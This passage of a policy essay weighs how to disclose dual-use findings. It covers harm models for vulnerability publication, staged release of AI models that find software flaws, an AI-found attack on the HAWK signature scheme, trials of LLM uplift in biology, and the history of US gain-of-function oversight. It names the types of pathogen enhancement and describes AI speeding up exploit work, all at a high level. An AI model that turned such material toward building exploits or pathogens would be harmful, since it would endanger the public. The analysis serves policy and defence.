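
| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that both sides already know | Open source: program code that many experts can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning that many organisations need |

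Research on new attacks usually belongs in the bottom row, and the difficult cases are findings that help both attackers and defenders a lot. Swire warned in 2001 that a secret shared with thousands or millions of people will probably reach hackers too, so telling only the defenders is attractive in these cases but may not keep the finding from attackers.

Security experts have long rejected "security by obscurity", the belief that hiding how a system works protects it. Their case rested mostly on experience until *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gave it some theoretical support. In the paper's model, hackers choose which system to examine, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Criminals usually expect to earn more from a flaw than honest researchers do, so they are more willing to make the extra effort. Closed systems therefore attract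 a higher proportion of criminals, which makes a criminal more likely to find the first flaw.

The proof requires a fairly large number of hackers, including at least some honest ones who can examine an open system at no cost. It also concerns hiding a system's design, not withholding a method of attack. It supports letting honest researchers look for flaws more than it supports publishing everything they find.

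### A worked example

Suppose expected harm is proportional to q(1 − d), where q is the share of attackers capable of the attack and d is the share of attacks that defenders block. In this invented example, q is 0.10 and d is 0.20 before publication. Publication raises q to 0.15, and its effect on d depends on whether defenders have a good fix.

| Situation | q | d | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
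| Before publication | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Published, good fix | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Published, weak fix | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| Kept secret, with an 80% chance that attackers find it anyway | 0.10 or 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.112 |

Even though 50% more attackers can carry out the attack, harm falls by a quarter with a good fix, but it rises by almost a third with a weak one. To keep harm from rising, defenders have to block about 47% of attacks, more than twice the share they blocked before.

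This assumes that secrecy keeps q at 0.10. In the last row, attackers have an 80% chance of finding the result independently. If they do, q rises to 0.15 while uninformed defenders still block only 20% of attacks, so harm is 0.12. The expected harm of staying silent is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.112, which makes publishing better even with the weak fix. Staying silent is better than publishing with the weak fix only if the chance of independent discovery is below 62.5%.

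The formula ignores timing, which can reverse its answer. Attackers can use a finding as soon as they understand it, but defenders need time to build and install a fix. Suppose the figures measure harm per week. Publication raises harm from 0.08 to 0.12 a week until the good fix is in place, then lowers it to 0.02 a week below the original level. Publication therefore reduces total harm only if the fix stays useful for more than twice as long as it took to arrive. Real attackers do respond to publication, and *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

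Coordinated disclosure is meant to solve this problem. If defenders install the good fix before attackers learn about the flaw, q is still 0.10 while d is already 0.60, and harm falls to 0.04.

### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the release of AI models that can find software flaws. In its game, an AI company moves first. It can release a new model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both attackers and defenders. The two sides then race to find the same flaws, attempting one step a week.

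The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step up to shipping has a probability of success that depends on which AI model the attacker or defender has.

One of the models is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. If both sides have it, Landolt and colleagues' probabilities imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to exploit a single flaw, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender is faster on average.

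Better models don't automatically help defenders. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders were hardly better off overall. When defenders got Mythos Preview first, the frequency was 0.26. Withholding it from everyone gives defenders no lead, because both sides keep the old model. Across four successive releases, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, typically with a head start of 11 to 25 weeks. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

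The precise figures deserve little weight. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from test results, rather than measuring them from real attacks or repairs. They also assume that the company can tell defenders from attackers and that the model doesn't leak.

The game is about models, which a company can share in stages, but a paper can't be controlled this way once it is published. The nearest equivalent for papers is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers delay publishing a flaw so that it can be fixed first. Landolt and colleagues think AI is weakening this practice, because attackers with AI are more likely to find the same flaw during the delay. Once a patch is out, attackers can also use it to work out an exploit in hours, instead of the days or weeks this used to take.

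### An easy fix

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. It worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with one researcher who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. For the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

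Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). They could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this would have removed most of the reason to use HAWK, whose selling point was efficiency.

Disclosure was easy because nobody was using HAWK. There were no customers to warn or updates to install, and an attacker who read the paper had no real signatures to forge. Even a high q in the formula hardly matters in that case.

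Secrecy would also have achieved little. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already introduced this line of attack, though they said their work didn't affect HAWK's security. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week and that, in van Gent's view, only one modest step had been missing.

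The same attack would have been far harder to handle against a signature scheme that banks already relied on, because every user would have needed a replacement. Anthropic acknowledges that academics, governments and companies still have to work out what researchers should do in that case.

### From a paper to a working attack

The case for restricting uses and leaving research free is strongest when research findings are hard to put into practice. Carrying out an attack after reading about it may require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

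The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which in the early 1990s had plenty of money, its own laboratories, members with scientific training and access to the published literature. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, but its attempts to use them caused no known deaths. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum's failures in biology show that published knowledge isn't always enough, but this was a single group, and one with a few better biologists might have succeeded.

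The toxic-molecule experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022 produced a list of predicted molecules, but the team didn't make any of them. An attacker would still have to make a molecule and deliver it to victims without being caught. The experiment made design much easier, but attackers were not short of designs. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that some of the toxic molecules on the list were already known.

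The gap is much narrower for software. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment). The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded during testing to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. The researchers said it didn't work outside their laboratory setup. ESET's specialists noticed that it looked unfinished but couldn't tell from the file that it was research, so a rule based on a project's purpose would not have helped them.

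### Trials of AI help in biology

If tacit knowledge protects the public, it matters whether AI can supply it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

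Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

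AI helped far more with work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues gave written questions and computing tasks to 10 novices without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure can't be compared directly with 1.4 because the studies measured different things, but together they suggest that AI gives most of its help before lab work begins.

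Testing novices may also miss the people who would benefit most. Chan and colleagues suspect that users with some university training in biology gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a wrong answer. These users are closer to the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Much stronger models have appeared since Hong and colleagues ran their trial. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis whose authors think people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, since current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. But the trial showed that accurate guidance doesn't guarantee a beginner will succeed.

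Robots may be a more direct way around the barrier. Chan and colleagues report that a model wrote scripts that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA, and that another automated system grew cells about as well as people do. But few amateurs own such equipment, and its owners can decide who uses it.

### AI agents that reproduce papers

When a finding exists entirely on a computer, the equivalent test is whether an AI agent can read the paper and reproduce the result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. Where the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced the result for 41% of the papers. The best score was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had no code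 to start from. Each group contained different papers, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much withholding code slows an agent down. None of the four agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

In other tests too, agents often completed part of a task but seldom all of it. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best earned 59.08% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks, and there were 71 tasks that none of the ten fully reproduced. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models an hour and a single graphics processor for each paper. Those agents also fell well short of perfect scores, and had more trouble with recent papers.

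These results probably understate what an attacker could do. The agents had to match a particular published result, whereas an attacker only needs something that works, can choose the easiest of many papers, and loses little by failing. Wu and colleagues found that agents were weakest at validating their results, but attackers need that skill less because they can try an attack on a test machine and see whether it works. Anthropic's researchers could verify the HAWK attack by running it. Mythos Preview also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but that attack was far too slow to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

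In June 2026, four researchers published a paper proposing a much faster attack on HAWK, which they hadn't yet tested. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, then used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to model much of the method in two days, with perhaps a few hundred prompts. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of the problem and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. These results led him to find a mistaken assumption in their paper, so in this case faster reproduction helped show that the alarm was false.

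Saarinen also used AI to extend another published attack, on the McEliece encryption method. He solved public challenge problems in minutes on a laptop, and they were far harder than any solved before the contest closed in 2024. He doesn't claim to have broken the standard version of McEliece. Saarinen stresses that he had to direct the models throughout, and that they can't reliably do anything very advanced from a single request. AI sped up his work, but he already had the expertise to know what to ask for and when to doubt the answer.

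### Where the gap is closing

AI is shortening the time between a finding's publication and its use, quickly for software and much more slowly for laboratory biology. For software, this makes it harder to defend a rule that treats a written description as harmless and working code as dangerous, as Guan and colleagues' worm showed. Withholding code still seems to slow AI agents down, but the delay will shrink as they improve, and publishing a method will become more like releasing a tool.

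AI makes both publishing and silence more dangerous, so it doesn't follow that researchers should publish less. It lowers both ends of the Goldilocks zone by reducing the skill needed to apply a published finding and the skill needed to discover it independently. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI causes q to rise to 0.30 instead of 0.15 once attackers have the finding. Publishing with the good fix then leaves expected harm at 0.12, which is worse than the original 0.08. But if attackers still have an 80% chance of finding the result alone, the expected harm from silence is 0.208. A good fix also prevents more harm than it did before.

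In biology, an attacker still has to obtain physical materials, which gives other people a chance to intervene. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. A software attack has no such step. Someone with a suitable AI agent may be able to read about a flaw and exploit it without buying anything from a supplier who could refuse.

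## How biology oversees dual-use research

Biologists and governments have argued about dangerous research for half a century. In the United States, the resulting rules apply mostly to publicly funded research. A funding agency decides whether a study is too dangerous to support, ideally before it begins. In July 2026 the White House went further than any earlier administration and refused federal funds to a whole category of experiments, but it changed almost nothing for research done entirely on computers.

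### From accidents to misuse

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Most work could go ahead, riskier work needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait.

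The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and institutions that received its funding for such research had to follow them. The guidelines are still in force, though NIH (2026) proposed in August to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk work.

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda because they were concerned with accidents. Scientists have a personal interest in preventing accidents in their own laboratories, but they have less control over misuse, since the person who does the harm may be a stranger who read the paper.

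In 2001 an Australian team reported adding a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, in the hope of controlling mouse plagues by making mice infertile. Instead the altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones. Readers worried that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. The team hadn't been looking for a weapon, so a reviewer who read only their proposal could easily have missed the danger.

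The next year, Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by post. Anyone who wanted the virus had previously needed a sample of it, but now someone with enough skill could make it from the sequence. That made the sequence a data hazard in Bostrom's sense.

A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded in 2004 with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, namely those that would:

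- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted universities to review such experiments through their existing biosafety committees. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could advise but could not stop experiments or publication. The NSABB later approved publication of the 1918 influenza paper.

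### The H5N1 dispute

The board's hardest case began in 2011. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in birds. The ferrets that caught the viruses through the air survived, so it was unclear how deadly either virus would be in people.

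In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It hoped that officials and qualified scientists could receive those details privately. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to such experiments. The halt lasted about a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

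The board's compromise failed within months. Nobody had built a system for deciding who should receive the missing details, or for stopping recipients from passing them on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. After seeing revised manuscripts, the board approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared in full by June.

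The board was trying to contain a result that already existed. Fouchier had described his work at a conference, copies of the manuscripts were in circulation, and the viruses were in freezers. Intervening before the experiments would have avoided this, but the reviewers would have had to judge the danger without knowing whether the experiments would succeed. American policymakers have since mostly accepted that disadvantage and moved the decision earlier.

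### Four policies in twelve years

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces later policies back to the H5N1 papers. Much of the debate concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of this research is harmless, and the policies were meant for the small part that could make a dangerous pathogen worse.

| Policy | Research covered | Main reviewer |
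|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work with 15 listed agents and toxins that could have any of seven effects | Federal funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same agents and effects | Universities and other institutions, reporting to the agencies |
| 2017 | Work expected to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic | The funding department, before it pays |
| 2024 | Both kinds of work, with a longer list of agents | Investigators and institutions, then agencies or departments |

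The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to review the projects they already funded and reduce any risk of misuse. Agencies could ask a team to change an experiment or leave details out of a paper and, as a last resort, classify the work or stop funding it.

In 2014 the government gave universities part of the responsibility for oversight, reasoning that scientists understand their own projects best and that new dangers can appear after a grant begins. Researchers had to notify their employers about worrying projects, and an employer that failed to review them could lose federal money. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found only a handful that met the criteria.

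The 2017 guidance ended a pause in funding for some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses. It required special review only for pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid showed the weakness of that test, because a virus with a fairly low death rate can still kill millions if it spreads widely. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the NSABB proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. The board had also discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

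The government combined the earlier policies in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the result as broader than the old rules but narrower than a 2023 proposal. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* covered computer-only work in a short section headed "Voluntary Guidance". Universities could review risky computer models, but the policy didn't require them to do so as a condition of funding. In April 2025, the National Academies held a workshop on gaps in the safeguards for sharing computational studies, models and tools.

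The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than a year.

### The 2026 test for dangerous research

The United States Government's replacement, dated July 20, 2026, introduces a category called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A project must meet two conditions to be included.

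The first condition is that the project seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes with a biological agent:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening natural immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or preventive drugs, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
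6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Making the agent more harmful includes creating mirror organisms. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The list is nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and most of it goes back to Fink's committee. But the earlier policies used such lists to select projects for a closer look, whereas under the new policy the government won't fund projects that meet the list. The 1918 influenza reconstruction would now meet the seventh outcome.

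The government also dropped the list of named agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. A list is easy to apply, but it misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include. The new definition covers any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can cause disease in a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment.

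The other condition is that the project could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that ruins trade in an important crop. This condition has to exclude much ordinary microbiology, because changing which plants a common mould can infect might meet the fifth outcome. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The definition also allows an information hazard to count as a negative consequence, so in principle a project could qualify because of what other people would learn from it.

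Projects that could produce one of the outcomes, with similarly serious consequences, are called potential DGOF research. Agencies may fund them only after a review confirms that they aren't DGOF research. So whether a project faces a ban or a review depends largely on whether it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or only the "potential" for one. The policy describes potential as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't specify how much more likely an outcome has to be before the risk is substantial.

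A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh the possible harm of research against its benefit for developing vaccines and treatments, but elsewhere the policy describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance". An applicant whose experiment is dangerous but might lead to a vaccine can't easily tell which passage reviewers will apply.

### From the investigator to the review body

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, who leads the project, has to decide whether it is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. Most biologists will presumably attest that their project is neither, which the government calls a negative attestation. A university official certifies that the application is truthful.

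If the project might qualify, the investigator takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which goes to the agency with the proposal. If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, they prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan's main purpose is to change the experiment so that it won't produce a listed outcome, and it can't simply describe safe conditions for producing one. It can also include cybersecurity, locked laboratories and early notice to journals.

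The agency then sends the file to a single government-wide review body of officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 for an expedited review in an emergency or a matter critical to national security. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details.

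The government calls this an "independent third-party" body. It is more independent than a panel inside the agency that wants to fund the project, the arrangement Evans and colleagues criticised. But the funding agencies jointly set it up, government officials sit on it, and the agency funding the project still makes the final decision. Its independence will depend on its members and on whether agencies ever overrule them.

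After approval, the university reviews each project at least once a year. If at any point the work may have become DGOF research, the investigator has to stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule is meant for cases like mousepox, where the danger appeared only in the results.

The system's weak point is that an investigator can wrongly attest that a project is harmless, whether by mistake or on purpose. Funding agencies check the attestations for proposals they are considering, and the review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, though it could audit far fewer. If the government received 40,000 negative attestations in a year, a number chosen only for illustration, the body could audit at most 10,000, which would be a lot for one committee, and the other 30,000 would escape a random audit.

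Severe penalties are supposed to make up for the low chance of detection. An investigator or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant contracts will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times what the government lost. A university that depends on federal grants could hardly survive five years without them. The threat of losing them may encourage honesty, but it also gives a cautious university good reason to discourage any project near the boundary.

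The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for potential DGOF research, and it requires authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. It does not create a general power to censor papers. After the H5N1 dispute, the government evidently preferred to address concerns about research before a paper was written.

### Research that stays on a computer

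The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if a computer produced the design. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software or using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". The exception is research involving an entity of concern, which means work in a country the government lists as a concern, or work done outside the United States by a listed institution or person.

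Suppose a university team applies for a federal grant to build an AI model that predicts how a respiratory virus might evolve to escape existing vaccines. The team hopes to help manufacturers update vaccines before new variants spread.

**Designing.** The team trains the model on public genetic sequences and uses it to design variants that vaccines wouldn't stop. If a laboratory made some of those variants, they could easily meet the second outcome. But the team has only text files, so the policy doesn't prohibit the work. The investigator probably still has to sign a negative attestation, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics.

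Suppose a programmer at an institute in a country of concern offers to collaborate on improving the model. If the team accepted, the government would no longer fund the project, even though nobody would handle a virus. If the same programmer moved to Ohio and joined the team there, the clause wouldn't necessarily apply, because it concerns where the research takes place.

The team wants to post the model and its highest-scoring designs online. The ban on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research doesn't prevent this. Under the policy, universities should avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy has no guidance on how to recognise such information in a computer model.

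The team adds one sentence to its proposal, stating that it will build the ten highest-scoring variants to test the predictions. The whole procedure now applies, from the initial analysis to the federal review body. If the reviewers see a substantial risk of producing a dangerous vaccine-resistant virus, the government can't fund the experiment. The team might instead propose to test harmless particles that carry the relevant viral protein but can't reproduce, which is the kind of change a mitigation plan is meant to produce.

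The team can't avoid the review by splitting the work into two grants. A later proposal to make the variants would fall under the policy because it contains a plan to create an agent, no matter who designed the agent or when. But the rule applies only if someone seeks federal money to make them. If the team posts its designs, a privately funded laboratory could build them without submitting anything to the review body.

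There are decent reasons for drawing the line at laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works, and many designs may not. A ban on risky designs would also be hard to write without covering drug-discovery software. And the line is easy to apply, because a university can usually tell whether a project includes laboratory work.

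The main objection is that the policy may not cover the person who eventually makes a published design. The Congressional Research Service also cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools fail to detect. Under the government's own definition, information can be a serious harm, yet the clause exempts projects that produce only information. The clause makes more sense on the assumption that controls on making and obtaining dangerous materials will work. A separate White House policy on screening DNA orders, released in November, relies on the same assumption and assigns duties to suppliers and customers, not necessarily to the developers of design tools.

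The government has left room to revise its policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power over individual projects. Officials must also review the whole policy at least every four years, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

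### Research without federal money

What the 2026 policy requires depends on who pays for a study and where it takes place.

| Situation | Is DGOF research banned? | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | Yes | Attestation, and federal review of potential DGOF research |
| Private money at an institution with federal life sciences funding | No | The institution must look for such work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
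| Institution with no federal funding | No | None, though the government encourages equivalent oversight |

An institution in the last row that ignores the encouragement may find it harder to get federal funding later. That gives a university a real incentive to comply, but much less of one to a company with rich investors and no interest in grants. The National Academies described much the same gap in 2017, and it has remained even though the policy has been replaced twice.

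The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, applies to privately funded laboratories as well as government-funded ones. But according to the Congressional Research Service, it is the only part of US federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight with enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only the agents on its list. A private company working with an unlisted virus could therefore do an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund.

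The White House can't close this gap through grant conditions. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require legislation, and it refers the problem to an interagency working group.

### Criticism and defence

The strongest complaints are about the policy's wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight of pathogen research, but it said that the new definitions are broad, the line between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) and potential DGOF research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. It predicted that the policy would shut down work the country needs to prepare for outbreaks.

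Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter controls since the H5N1 experiments, has also criticised the text. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is more damaging than ASM's because he can't be accused of defending his own freedom to do such experiments. He had cautiously supported the executive order in 2025, when other scientists were already complaining about vague language.

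Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. But she told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" about that year's policy because it seemed designed to avoid a chilling effect. Her reactions suggest that critics object more to a ban with uncertain limits than to review itself.

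Other critics doubt that a ban is the right tool. Allen Segal of ASM, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. That would reduce accidents but do little to stop a hostile reader from copying a published method. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that a single body can apply the same standard to proposals that different agencies used to judge separately.

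The government defends the policy on the premise that some experiments are too risky to run, whatever they might teach. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH's director, announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* and called it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Nextgov, he also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the whole research enterprise must monitor risks and that scientists, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. In its summary of the policy, the United States Government says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research and promises that an impartial, public-facing review will restore trust.

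These arguments are partly compatible, since someone can accept that a few experiments should never happen and still think the definition covers far too many. Bhattacharya's case is fairly convincing for an experiment whose stated aim is to make a deadly virus spread more easily. It is weaker for the much larger number of projects with a small chance of a listed outcome, where the decision depends on how reviewers interpret words like "substantial". ASM's prediction that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks is unproven, since the new review system has no record of decisions yet. Agencies could answer many of the complaints about wording by publishing examples of projects that do and don't meet the definition.

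### Waiting for the guidance

Those examples would belong in the guidance that funding agencies have to give research institutions. Counting from July 20, the agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue the guidance. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to create their review entities. The policy isn't entirely consistent about the guidance deadline, because an earlier passage gives departments 180 days for implementation guidance instead of 120.

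The agencies appear to have missed the November date. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist in late November, with advice for institutions to keep monitoring for guidance. The list already included NIH's November 13 instructions on DNA-order screening, so its editors were keeping up with new notices.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potential DGOF research on hold until NIH has set its own requirements, so their investigators can't yet use the new procedure to show that the work is safe. The vaccine-escape team could train its model in the meantime, but it would have to wait before seeking government funding to make any of the variants.

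## Where the comparison between biology and AI holds and where it fails

American rules for dangerous biology rely on public funding, physical organisms and the fact that experiments can go wrong in the laboratory. AI research shares some of the problems those rules address but lacks several of the features that make the rules enforceable. Some of these differences favour earlier control, closer to the research question, while others favour later control, closer to the use of a finished system.

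### What the two fields share

Reviewers in both fields have to weigh benefits that nobody can estimate well. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that scientists disagree about how useful gain-of-function research has been. For language models, researchers have catalogued 21 types of harm, but the benefits are hard to quantify. The comparison is weaker for research on software flaws, which often has an obvious benefit. For instance, the attack on HAWK kept a weak method out of an American standard.

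Both fields also include experiments that will probably hurt nobody but could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths, yet scientists could run a hundred such experiments with a 99% chance of causing no pandemic. A clean safety record is therefore poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. The same problem applies to research on self-spreading attack programs, but not to phishing research, because phishing attacks are frequent and mostly small.

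Scientists with a stake in the outcome review much of the dual-use research in biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticise the NIH's role in overseeing research it also funds, as Evans and colleagues do. They add that the NIH has delegated decisions to committees at the institutions that do the research. They accept that this protects academic freedom but doubt that the reviewers are objective enough about risk. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they assess models they hope to sell.

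Nobody can recall a published result or a released model, but some results stay dangerous longer than others. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have installed the patch, whereas a recipe for a deadly virus might still work decades later. Mistakes in publishing are therefore easier to recover from in computer security than in virology.

### Where AI differs

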